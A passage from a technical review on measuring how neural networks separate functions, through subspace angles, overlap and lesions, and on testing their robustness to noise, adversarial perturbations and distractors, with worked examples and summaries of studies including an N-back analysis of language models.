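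The angle says nothing about noise, so Cho and colleagues combine it with the *Bhattacharyya overlap* between the activity patterns for different conditions. They fit a normal distribution to each condition, with mean μ and covariance Σ, using examples that they did not use to find the subspaces. For two conditions, the overlap is

exp[−⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)] · √(√(|Σ₁||Σ₂|) / |Σ|)

where Σ is the average of the two covariances and |Σ| is its determinant. Identical distributions give 1, and distributions that hardly overlap give nearly 0. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the formula reduces to exp(−d²/8σ²), where *d* is the distance between the means. At a distance of 2, the overlap is 0.14 for noise of 0.5 and 0.61 for noise of 1.

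The average overlap across all pairs can be low even when the pairs that matter most overlap heavily. For ten evenly spaced sizes whose neighbours overlap by 0.61, the average is only about 0.15, because most pairs are far apart. An evaluator should therefore also report the overlap between neighbouring conditions.

Amplifying one unit's activation along with its noise can change the angle but not the overlap. In the rotated gripper code, size and position lie along (1, 1) and (−1, 1). If the first unit's activation triples, the directions become (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the angle shrinks from 90 to 37 degrees. A readout can undo this by dividing its weight on that unit by three. The angle therefore predicts noise problems only if the noise is about equally strong in all units, as in the leakage calculation.

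### Lesions after a change of coordinates

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the parts they identify. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test this with lesions. They transform a layer's activity h into new coordinates z = Qh and divide these into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. The matrix Q comes from one of three families, each of which contains the one before:

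- Permutations reorder the units, so they can find functions that occupy different units.
- Rotations can find functions that occupy perpendicular subspaces.
- Bounded invertible linear maps can also stretch the activity, so they can find functions whose subspaces are not perpendicular. A limit on the condition number, the ratio of the strongest stretch to the weakest, rules out extreme distortion.

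For recurrent networks, the team trains Q together with a linear readout for each block, so that each block contains enough information for its own task. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step they transform the activity, set one block to zero, transform it back and let the network continue. The *double dissociation index* is

max[min(target drops) − max(side effects), 0]

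A target drop is the accuracy lost on the task that a lesion should harm, and a side effect is the accuracy lost on the other task. The index is positive only if the smaller target drop exceeds the larger side effect.

The team trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and compared two of the tasks that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus units, whose activations are always positive, and others used tanh units, whose activations lie between −1 and 1.

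| Decomposition | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The single-unit analysis ranks units by how much more their activity varies during one task than during the other. In the softplus networks, 74% of units clearly favoured one task, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Searching for a better assignment of tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. The tanh networks are not modular at the level of single units, but the two functions separate after a rotation.

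The small decline from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from imperfect fitting, since every rotation is also an allowed linear map. The index also has a lower maximum in practice than its formula allows. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction is correct 20% of the time. The intact networks were more than 95% accurate, so the index would be about 0.75 to 0.8 if each lesion reduced its target task to guessing and spared the other. The softplus networks came close to this range, but the tanh networks did not.

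### A direction that predicts but does not matter

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. A bounded linear map separated the two functions, but no reordering or rotation did, whatever size the team gave the subspaces.

| Lesion | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
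| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The target drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the larger side effect is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so the practical maximum is 0.37. The separation is strong, but it is incomplete because removing the remainder harmed both tasks.

Rotations probably fail because the two subspaces are not perpendicular, so deleting all activity along one also removes part of the other. A linear map can instead split the activity into one part for each function and delete only one part.

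In the same networks, the team found the single directions that best predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals. These directions explained 77% and 76% of the variance and were nearly perpendicular. Deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks did not depend on them, even though motion and colour would count as almost perfectly separate by this angle.

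### Separation created by the fitted map

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have, because a suitable stretch can make any two distinct directions perpendicular, however close they are. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this. In the motion and colour networks, the fitted maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers averaged 0.010.

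The method also failed, as it should, to separate the task of choosing the stronger stimulus from versions that added a delay or a second set of stimuli to ignore, because these tasks share much of their computation. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052.

Similar controls supported their results on image models. After a bounded linear map was applied to Swin-Base, a transformer, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 1.1 after a reordering of units. With randomly shuffled labels, it stayed close to 1 for every type of map. As expected, the team could not separate an image's exact content from its category, because the content determines the category. ResNets, an older family of image models, showed little separation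 of style under any map. These tests compare neighbours and involve no lesions, so they show where the information lies but not whether the models use it.

The controls make it unlikely that the method separates arbitrary functions, but a separation that requires extreme stretching may still be useless to a noisy readout. Some of the Swin-Base maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. In a plane, a map needs that much stretching to make two directions perpendicular if they start about 0.01 degrees apart, and cancelling one of them would amplify noise by a factor of about 5,000. In a large layer, the strongest stretching may affect directions that don't matter, so a high condition number suggests a problem but doesn't prove there is one.

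### Matching the measure to the disturbance

The table shows the measures for five codes for a gripper. The gripper's objects are small or large and on the left or right, and all four combinations are equally common. Smearedness is summed over concept pairs, and the disentanglement column assumes that the probe receives units scaled to equal variance.

| Code | Smearedness | Disentanglement | Information gap | Principal angle | Simplest map that separates the factors |
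|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per factor | 0 bits | 1 | 1 | 90° | Reordering |
| The same, with a copy of the size unit | 0 bits | 1 | 0.5 | 90° | Reordering |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 90° | Rotation |
| Rotated, with one unit amplified threefold | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 37° | Bounded linear map |
| One unit per combination | 1.2 bits | 0 | 0 | 90° | Rotation, for a linear readout |

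If all units have equal noise, a disentanglement score of 0 is misleading for the rotated code, because a linear readout recovers size from it exactly as well as from separate units. The amplified code also scores 0, but at the same total activity, cancelling position leaves 2.8 times as much noise variance in its size readout as in the rotated code's. Only the angle between the size and position directions shows this difference.

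When the danger is losing units, the angle is the misleading measure. It is 90 degrees for both the separate and the rotated code, but losing any unit of the rotated code corrupts the size readout. The tanh networks may have the same weakness, since their two functions share units. Saha and colleagues leave open what each level of separation implies for robustness.

The code with one unit per combination also has an angle of 90 degrees. But at equal energy, its average patterns for small and large objects are 1.4 apart, compared with 2 in the separate code, so a linear readout of size makes more errors. Evaluators who report the angle should therefore also report the distance between these averages relative to the noise.

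At a minimum, a builder should report four results:

1. The accuracy of a linear readout on combinations of factors that it did not see in training, next to its accuracy on a random code of the same size.
2. Disentanglement or smearedness, to show whether single units mix the factors.
3. The principal angle and the overlap between neighbouring conditions, next to the values for the same network before training.
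4. The accuracy on both tasks before and after each lesion, with the readout frozen. Lesions of random subspaces of the same size provide a baseline, and if the subspaces come from a fitted map, so does a map fitted to shuffled labels. The map's condition number belongs in the report too.

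## Testing against noise

To find out whether a network tolerates noise, researchers have to add noise of known strength and measure how well the network still does its task. A high separation score is not enough to establish this. Researchers who have run such tests disagree about whether separation helps, partly because they separated different things and added the noise in different places.

### Setting up the test

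The gripper needs separate tests with noise in the camera image and noise at the hidden layer, because the earlier layers can shrink or amplify image noise before it reaches the hidden layer. If a network with separate representations does better only when the noise is in the image, the advantage probably comes from its earlier layers. If it also does better with noise at the hidden layer, the advantage comes from the hidden layer's code or the readout.

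The effect of noise depends on its strength relative to the signal. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is harmless in a layer whose activations vary by 2 but destroys the signal in one whose activations vary by 0.05. Engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the signal's variance divided by the noise's variance. At 20 dB the noise has a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −20 dB the noise is ten times as large. A test needs several noise strengths because which code is better can depend on the strength, as with the separate and mixed codes for three binary factors.

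Robustness to noise is harder to compare when networks differ in clean accuracy (accuracy without added noise). Suppose noise lowers one network's accuracy from 80% to 60% and another's from 70% to 56%. The first is still more accurate, but it loses more points (20 against 14) and keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy (75% against 80%). It is best to compare networks with the same clean accuracy, for instance by choosing suitable checkpoints from training. Otherwise, the builder should report both the accuracy in noise and the share kept. For tasks where guessing scores well, the builder should subtract the accuracy expected from guessing from both the clean and noisy accuracies before calculating the share.

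The readout stays frozen throughout, both networks receive the same noise samples, and each design needs several training seeds. If one network is trained with noise, the other should be too.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

Tests with random noise measure a network's average performance under that noise. An *adversarial* test searches for the small change to the input that increases the error most. The search usually follows the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, with a limit on how much each pixel can change.

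These two tests can rank codes differently. If a readout sums its units with weights w, and each unit has independent noise of standard deviation ε, the output noise has standard deviation ε√(Σw²). An attacker who can shift every unit by up to ε can move the output by εΣ|w|, by matching the direction of each shift to the sign of the unit's weight. The table shows both results for a size signal of 1, held by one unit or spread evenly over 100.

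| How the units carry the signal | Random noise in the output | Worst-case shift |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | ε | ε |
| 100 units with the same total energy | ε | 10ε |
| 100 full-strength copies | 0.1ε | ε |

At equal energy, spreading the signal doesn't change the effect of random noise but increases the worst-case shift tenfold. Full-strength copies reduce the effect of random noise but give no extra protection against an attacker. If the attacker's limit applies to the overall length of the change instead of to each unit, the first two rows become identical, because a rotation preserves lengths. A claim about worst-case robustness therefore has to state the attacker's limit.

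A gradient-based attack can also fail because the gradient is uninformative, even though another input change of the same size would succeed. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a fragile network look robust.

### Evolved networks with noisy sensors

Hintze and colleagues introduced smearedness, a measure of how much nodes mix or share concepts, and used it to compare three types of network in a catching game. Blocks fall diagonally from a height of 32 steps, and an agent has to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. The agent has four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, so it has to move into position, watch the block for several steps and remember what it saw.

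The team tested *Markov Brains*, which are sets of logic gates that read and write binary states, and two types of network with continuous activations, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs. They evolved 400 populations of each type for 10,000 generations, and 154 Markov Brains, 64 LSTMs and 130 recurrent networks reached a perfect score. The main comparison of noise tolerance included only these networks, so they all performed equally well without noise.

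At every step, each sensor had a fixed probability of giving a random reading instead of the true one. Half of these random readings are correct by chance, so a probability of 0.2 makes 10% of readings wrong, or about 13 of the 128 readings in a 32-step fall. The team tested each network 20 times at each noise level.

Markov Brains tolerated the noise best, followed by LSTMs and then recurrent networks. Markov Brains also had the least smeared representations, and recurrent networks had the most smeared. Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make networks vulnerable to noise. They support this with a line relating smearedness to robustness, but they fitted it to only three points, the averages for each network type. If the two properties were unrelated, the three types would still fall in the predicted order one time in six. The averages also include networks that never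 reached a perfect score, so differences in performance without noise may have affected the line.

The network types also differ in ways that could affect noise tolerance directly. Each logic gate in a Markov Brain reads at most four inputs, so it cannot pass on noise from a sensor it does not read, whereas the other two types connect nearly everything to everything. Noise can also shift a continuous activation slightly, but not a binary state. Comparing more and less smeared networks of the same type would control for these differences. Hintze and colleagues plotted the individual networks but fitted the line only to the averages.

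### Features with a single meaning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary and monosemantic features in ResNet-18 image networks. The ordinary features came from contrastive learning without labels. The monosemantic features came either from a non-negative version of that training or from a top-K sparse autoencoder attached to the ordinary network. They froze the features and trained a linear classifier on each set.

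They found the largest effect when they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and then measured accuracy on clean images with correct labels. The table gives the results for ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Wrong labels in training | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
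| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A classifier can learn even when 90% of the labels are wrong, because the errors are spread over 99 classes. Among the images of any class, the correct label appears on 10% and each wrong label on only about 0.9%. On CIFAR-100, a set of smaller images, non-negative training led by 9.2 percentage points with 90% wrong labels, although it trailed by 1.7 points with clean labels.

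This kind of noise corrupts the readout's training, not the signal it receives in use, as if a technician had entered many wrong sizes while calibrating the gripper. The result suggests that a readout is less likely to learn the errors if each of its features has a single meaning. This explanation fits a related test in which Zhang and colleagues retrained whole networks on only 10% of the labelled images. The non-negative version was less accurate on its training images but 3.9 points more accurate on new ones.

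In a separate experiment, classifiers learned from clean images and then had to classify images with added uniform or Gaussian noise. Both kinds of monosemantic features gave higher accuracy than ordinary features, and the gap grew with the noise. Accuracy on clean images was almost equal, so it cannot account for the difference.

The sparse autoencoder is a more informative comparison than non-negative training because it uses the same underlying network as the ordinary features. Non-negative training changes the whole encoder, which may then suppress noise before it reaches the features. But besides separating meanings, the sparse autoencoder keeps only the 256 largest of 2,048 values, which could remove noise whether or not the remaining features have single meanings. Applying the same top-K step after a random linear map would show how much of the gain comes from discarding small values.

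Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which is weaker than their experiments. They compare two ways of using a single unit to decide which of two features, x₁ and x₂, is larger. The monosemantic unit holds only x₁, while the polysemantic unit combines both features as x₁ − x₂. They score each unit by dividing the difference between the two classes' average activations by the product of the classes' standard deviations. The polysemantic unit scores higher when the labels are correct, but the monosemantic unit scores higher once at least 25% of them are wrong.

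However, this score depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling them doubles the difference between the averages but quadruples the product of the standard deviations, which halves the score without changing how well the classes separate. The correlation between the unit and the label does not depend on scale. Random label flips multiply that correlation by the same factor for both units, so they don't change which unit has the stronger correlation. The polysemantic unit has the stronger correlation at any noise rate below 50%, as expected when the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct label.

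The team also simulated 40 features in 20 dimensions. Superposition gave higher accuracy without noise but lower accuracy with 90% wrong labels or with noisy inputs. Each feature was active 80% of the time. Superposition works best for features that are rarely active, so the simulated features probably interfered with each other much more than features would in a network that has learned to use superposition well.

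### Less selective units

An experiment that directly changed the selectivity of units suggests the opposite. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image networks with an extra loss term that rewards or penalises the units' average class selectivity. They then tested the networks on images with many kinds of corruption, each at several strengths.

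Lowering selectivity generally improved accuracy on corrupted images. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. Accuracy improved for 14 of the 15 types in a larger network, ResNet50, and for 14 of 19 in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. Raising selectivity in the ResNet18 made little difference at first and then lowered accuracy.

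Some of this gain could come from higher clean accuracy. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) controls for this by dividing each network's accuracy on corrupted images by its accuracy on clean ones. Lower selectivity still helped on 12 of 15 corruption types for the ResNet18 and 15 of 19 for the ResNet20, so clean accuracy explains only part of the effect. Most of these corruptions, such as blur and fog, are not random noise, so an average over all of them is weak evidence about noise alone. But lower selectivity improved the ResNet18's raw accuracy on every type, including those that add random noise to the pixels.

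Adversarial attacks strong enough to outweigh differences in clean accuracy reversed the ranking, and networks with more selective units were more accurate. Leavitt and Morcos found that gradient masking did not fully explain the reversal. Selectivity made no clear difference on unaltered photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

Their explanation starts from the finding that the outputs of less selective networks respond more strongly to tiny changes in the image. Individual units in these networks also respond more consistently from image to image, so an attacker can rely on more of them at once. The explanation is plausible, but sensitivity alone does not prove it. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles its sensitivity without changing any decision, so sensitivity has to be compared with the gap between the outputs for the top two classes.

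Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Adversarial training images raised it, while AugMix, a training method that mixes altered copies of each image, lowered it. So optimizing a network for one kind of robustness may weaken the other by changing selectivity.

### Reconciling the two results

Zhang and colleagues found that more selective features helped against random image noise, while Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective units helped. One likely reason is that they changed different layers. Zhang and colleagues changed the features that feed the classifier, and their sparse autoencoder left all earlier layers unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity in all the convolutional layers, including early ones that detect edges and textures. Edges and textures are useful for recognising many classes, so forcing an edge detector to favour one class may damage the features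 that later layers need.

The training methods also differed in which features they encouraged. CIFAR10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that responds equally to all animals and never to vehicles has one clear meaning, but its class selectivity is only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9) = 0.29. A reward for selectivity would push this unit to favor one kind of animal. Non-negative training and sparse autoencoders would not, because they use no class labels. The measurements differ less, because Zhang and colleagues also use class labels to score features. Their score is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the most common class, so the animal unit would score only about 17%.

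The two studies also tested different ranges of selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos's networks benefited when selectivity fell below its ordinary level, while Zhang and colleagues raised it above that level. A modest increase did little harm in the ResNet18, so the results conflict less than the main findings suggest. An experiment could test the explanation based on layers by changing selectivity only in the last hidden layer, then adding Gaussian noise to networks with equal clean accuracy.

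### Superposition and adversarial examples

The adversarial results are easier to reconcile with the case for separation, because overlap between features can give an attacker more ways to move a readout. With three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, as in the earlier example of superposition, a linear readout for the first feature returns

x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

An attacker who can shift each feature by ε can move this output by 2ε, compared with ε if the features did not overlap. If each feature instead receives independent random noise with standard deviation ε, the output noise has a standard deviation of only 1.22ε.

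The gap widens with more features. If 100 other features each leak into the readout with a weight of 0.1, the worst-case shift is 11ε, but the random noise is only 1.4ε. Slight overlap among many features can therefore have little effect in a random-noise test but a large effect in an adversarial one.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can move all the features at once by changing the image, which may not be possible. It also assumes a linear readout, but a threshold that removes weak activations would block some of the interference, so the attacker would need a larger change. The calculation agrees with the higher adversarial robustness of selective networks, but Leavitt and Morcos measured how selective units were, not how much features overlapped. A direct test would vary the overlap while keeping clean accuracy and the size limit on the attacker's changes fixed.

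### Training with noisy inputs

Researchers can also train an encoder on noisy images without trying to separate its internal representations. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) compared the benefits of disentanglement and training noise in 1,080 β-VAEs. The networks learned from simulated images of a robot finger next to a cube, which varied in seven factors, such as joint angles and the cube's position. Half of the networks received noisy images during training. Many of the networks that learned from pairs of images differing in one factor developed almost perfectly disentangled representations.

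The team then trained readouts to predict the factors from each network's code and tested them under new conditions. In some tests, the cube had a colour that appeared in the encoder's training data but not in the readout's. In others, the colour appeared in neither, or the images were real photographs of the robot.

| What was new in the test | Effect of disentanglement | Effect of noise in training |
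|---|---|---|
| Colours new only to the readout | Lower error, especially with decision trees | None |
| Colours or photographs new to the encoder | Minor | Much lower error |

Decision trees benefit most from disentanglement because they split the data on one unit at a time. The other readouts were small neural networks, which can combine units to undo a mixture. Their error was mildly correlated with disentanglement.

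The pattern makes sense for the gripper, because giving size its own unit does not correct the encoder when it misjudges an object's size in an unfamiliar image. Noise in training can make the encoder less sensitive to unfamiliar details. An encoder trained with noise located the cube with an average error below 5% of the range of positions on each axis, even in real photographs.

The evidence for training noise is also stronger in one respect. Dittadi and colleagues trained every combination of settings with and without noise, which isolated its effect, while their result for disentanglement is a correlation across networks that also differed in other ways. But the training noise was unusually well chosen, because besides fine pixel noise it contained broad light and dark patches designed to resemble the uneven lighting in the real photographs. The tests also used unfamiliar images rather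 than images with increasing amounts of random noise, so they do not show how training noise or disentanglement would affect performance as noise increases.

### Quantised codes

The studies so far put noise into the input or the labels. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) added it to the internal representation. A *holographic reduced representation* stores several pairs of symbols and values in one long vector. For the gripper, the network would combine a vector for "size" with one for "large" by circular convolution, which produces a vector that resembles neither. It would do the same for "position" and "left" and add the two results. To read the size, it would combine the sum with an approximate inverse of the "size" vector, which returns the vector for "large" plus noise from the other pair.

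In the trained model, the code has 512 numbers and holds nine pairs. A small network cleans each retrieved value, and the model then replaces it with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, a step called *quantisation*. Each factor should end up in its own pair, but every pair is spread over all 512 numbers, so individual units mix the factors.

The team added Gaussian noise to the codes at strengths from 20 to −20 dB and measured how well the decoder rebuilt the images. The holographic model did best, closely followed by a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that quantises its code but does not store symbol-value pairs. Three other models did considerably worse: a β-VAE, a version of it that penalises total correlation, and a quantised model called QLAE.

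Separation alone cannot explain this ranking. A modularity score measures how far each part of the code is limited to one factor. The holographic model averaged 0.68, QLAE 0.65 and the VQ-VAE 0.57, yet the VQ-VAE was nearly as robust as the best model and QLAE was among the weaker ones.

Quantisation better explains the performance of the two strongest models. After a small disturbance, a vector is still closest to the correct entry in the learned list, so the lookup removes the error completely. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues use this argument to explain the VQ-VAE's results. But QLAE also quantises its code, so the distance between the allowed values must matter as well.

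The length of the holographic code may matter just as much. In the team's analysis of random vectors, interference from the nine pairs gives each retrieved value a noise variance nine times that of the signal before anyone adds noise. Adding noise at 0 dB only doubles that variance. In a code of 512 numbers, the noise in each number has a standard deviation of √(18/512), or 0.19. Two random value vectors are about 1.41 apart, so the chance that noise brings the retrieved vector closer to a particular wrong value than to the right one is Q(1.41/0.375), or about 0.008%. With only 64 numbers, it would be about 9%.

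The trained vectors are not random, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that a long code can tolerate noise that would ruin a short one. The interference may also act as noise during training and so train the small network to clean up what it retrieves. An experiment to isolate the effect of separation would need codes with the same length, quantisation and cleaning that differ only in whether each factor has its own pair. It should also measure performance on a task such as choosing a grip width, since an accurately rebuilt image does not guarantee a correct decision.

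### Cleaning up the hidden state

Looking up the nearest stored vector is a one-step form of clean-up. A recurrent network can achieve something similar with *attractors*, states to which its activity returns after a small disturbance. Suppose one unit stores whether an object is small or large and repeatedly updates its activation h by

h ← tanh(2h)

This rule has two stable states, at about −0.96 and 0.96. If noise pushes the activation from 0.96 down to 0.3, the next four updates bring it to 0.54, 0.79, 0.92 and 0.95. But if noise pushes it below zero, it settles at −0.96, which is the wrong answer and just as stable as the right one.

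Clean-up is most useful when a network has to store something for a long time. If a unit keeps its value and receives independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every step, the noise adds up to a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps. A readout would then misread a large value as a small one about 17% of the time. If the network has enough updates between disturbances to return to its stable state, the errors do not build up, and only a single disturbance of almost ten standard deviations could change the answer.

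A network with two stable states can store only two sizes. More states allow finer distinctions, but they are closer together and easier to confuse. A network can instead have a continuous line of stable states, one for each size. Clean-up then removes noise that pushes the activity away from the line, but noise along the line still changes the remembered size.

Clean-up can protect even a thoroughly mixed code, in which size and position have no separate units or directions, as long as the stored patterns are far enough apart. Nonlinear mixing can increase those distances. A builder who attributes a network's noise tolerance to separation should therefore test separated and mixed codes, each with and without clean-up. If the separated code's advantage disappears when both codes have clean-up, the builder can choose between them on other grounds, such as how easily a new readout can learn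 from each.

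## Testing against distraction

Unlike random noise, a second object in view can shift all of the gripper's size estimates in the same direction. If noise gives each frame's estimate a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second object adds 0.3 to every estimate, averaging 25 frames reduces the noise to 0.1 but leaves the shift at 0.3. A distractor can also resemble the target so closely that the network responds to the wrong object, and a test with random noise would not reveal either problem.

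### Measuring bias and sensitivity

When a network gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether an object is large, a distractor can change how often it says yes without making it any worse at telling large from small. Signal detection theory separates these effects with a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of large objects that the network calls large, and the false-alarm rate is the share of small objects that it calls large. The measure d′ is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, d′ is 1.68. If a distractor in every scene raises these rates to 93% and 42%, accuracy falls from 80% to about 75%, but d′ is still 1.68, and moving the decision threshold would restore accuracy to 80%. If the distractor appears in only some scenes,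 no single threshold is best for every scene, and d′ falls too.

For a continuous estimate, a builder can measure the pull, which is the change in the estimate divided by the difference between the distractor's size and the target's. If the target is 4 cm wide, the distractor is 8 cm wide and the estimate moves from 4.0 to 4.6 cm, the pull is 15%. The average error may not show this pull at all, because the errors cancel if distractors are larger than the target as often as they are smaller.

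### Building matched trials

The cleanest test shows the same scene with and without the distractor. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, built such scenes for three simulated control tasks. For two of the tasks, they used an image-segmentation model to cut moving objects out of one recording, then recoloured them and pasted them into another. For the third, they tiled several recoloured scenes into one image. They made nine versions of each clean recording, with zero to eight distractors that looked like the target. The task, the actions, the goal and the target's path were the same in all nine.

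A builder could test the gripper in five steps:

1. Record clean trials, then add a second object that neither covers the target nor changes the correct grip width.
2. Make another copy in which the added object has the same area and movement but looks nothing like the target.
3. Vary the number of added objects and how closely their sizes match the target's.
4. Hide the target completely, to confirm that the task depends on seeing it.
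5. Run all versions on a network trained without distractors and on one trained with them, keeping the readouts frozen during the tests.

The first step is harder with text, because a distracting passage can easily change which answer is correct. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) therefore instructs the model that writes its distractors to stay on topic without changing the correct answer. The second step separates the effect of resemblance from that of extra input. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) does this for language models by fixing the length of the text and varying the share of passages that resemble the relevant one. Distractors that don't resemble the relevant passage vary in their effect, and *MUDDLE* (2026) cites evidence that some off-topic documents even improve answers.

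The fourth step can reveal that success on a test doesn't depend on what the network sees. In *CF-JEPA*, Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) found that a simulated robot arm moved a cube just as successfully when the scene was fully hidden. The controller only needed to know the goal, because separate software worked out the joint movements. High scores with distractors on that task are therefore weak evidence that the network sees the arm well.

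### Letters that almost match

The N-back task, borrowed from psychology, has distractors built in. A network reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two positions back is "t". The "r" three positions back is a *lure*, a matching letter in the wrong place.

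Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 language models on the N-back task, which requires judging whether each letter matches the one N positions earlier. The models had 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each series had 24 letters, including four lures, and the prompt showed the correct answers to earlier letters so that mistakes could not build up. At N = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of lures that matched a letter next to the target position, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Median d′, a measure of how well the models distinguished matches from non-matches, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4.

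A language model uses *attention* to combine the contents of earlier positions, giving each position a weight. Gong compared two explanations: the weights might be too spread out to identify the target, or they might identify it while the content of other letters corrupts the decision.

To find out which, Gong first identified the attention heads (parallel attention units within a layer) that matter most for the task. Gong ran a model on two series that differed only in the target letter, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. When models missed a match, the attention of the five most important heads was off target in a median of only 16%, 7% and 8% of cases for N = 2, 3 and 4. The largest model was an exception, with attention off target on 68% of its misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more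 heads, so five heads may give an incomplete picture.

Gong also trained a linear probe to distinguish true matches from lures using the model's activity at the current letter. The first two rows of the table give the probability that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen lure. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.63 | 0.58 |
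| Linear probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Share of the model's lure errors that the probe classifies correctly | 95% | 86% |

The models had computed the matching letter's location in a form that a single linear unit could read, but their answers barely reflected it. As with the motion and colour networks, information that a probe can find may not affect the network's decision, so Gong also changed the activity directly.

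The average activity patterns for the 20 letters in the test differ along 19 directions, which together carry letter identity. For each decision, Gong halved the activity along these directions in all layers for every earlier letter except the target. The table compares this halving with other changes, using up to 43 combinations of model and N.

| Change | Median effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Halve the letter content of distractors | +0.60 |
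| Remove the letter content of distractors completely | +0.46 |
| Sharpen the attention of the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Suppress a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the letter content of the target | −1.54 |

Halving the distractors' letter content raised d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations. In the largest model, it raised d′ on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38, above that model's normal 2-back score of 2.42.

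### Why removing content beats sharper attention

Gong explains the difference with a simple linear model of the readout. If an intervention removes a fraction α of every distractor's letter content, sensitivity becomes

d′(α) = [S + (1 − α)β] / √[(1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²]

Here S is the difference between matches and non-matches due to the target, and the bias β is the difference due to the distractors. β is negative when lures push non-matches towards "match". The variance σ_D² comes from the distractors' content, and σ_z² comes from everything else.

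Suppose S is 2, β is −0.4 and both variances are 1. Then d′ is 1.6/√2 = 1.13 with the distractors intact. Halving their content raises the numerator to 1.8 and lowers the total variance to 1.25, so d′ rises to 1.61. Removing the content completely would give a d′ of 2.0. The intervention raises d′ by reducing both a bias and a source of variance.

Sharpening one head can only remove the distractor content that enters through that head. If 95% of its attention is already on the target, sharpening can remove at most what the other 5% contributes. Suppressing 19 random directions removes less than 4% of the distractors' content on average, because even the smallest model's layers have 512 dimensions. The formula does not explain why halving the content worked better than removing all of it.

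The bound on sharpening fits missed matches better than lure errors. When models wrongly classified a lure as a match, a position next to the target received more attention than the target in 91–96% of cases, because the heads search for the current letter and the neighbouring position contained it. Gong's intervention removes letter identity before later layers compute their attention, so it may also prevent the heads from finding the lure. Consistent with this, most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 23% to 9% while hits hardly changed. Removing letter identity from what the heads pass on, but not from what they search, would show how much of the problem lies in the readout.

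The intervention also requires knowing which letter is the target. An experimenter has this information, but a model in use would first have to identify the target, so Gong presents the method only as a test of causes. Small two-layer transformers trained on the task reached a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6, so the weakness is not inherent in attention.

Wang and Sun (2025) found similar interference in a different memory task. In *Unable to Forget*, they gave language models a series of values for an item and asked for the latest one. Accuracy fell towards zero roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outdated values. This result shows how large the interference is, but not whether it arises in the search or the readout.

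### Protecting a memory from new input

Distraction is a harder problem for a recurrent network, because new input enters the same units that hold the memory. In *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (2025), Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues trained networks of 100 units to remember a direction. Each network received the direction for 100 milliseconds and had to output it after a delay of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds. In one version of the task, a second, irrelevant direction appeared during the delay.

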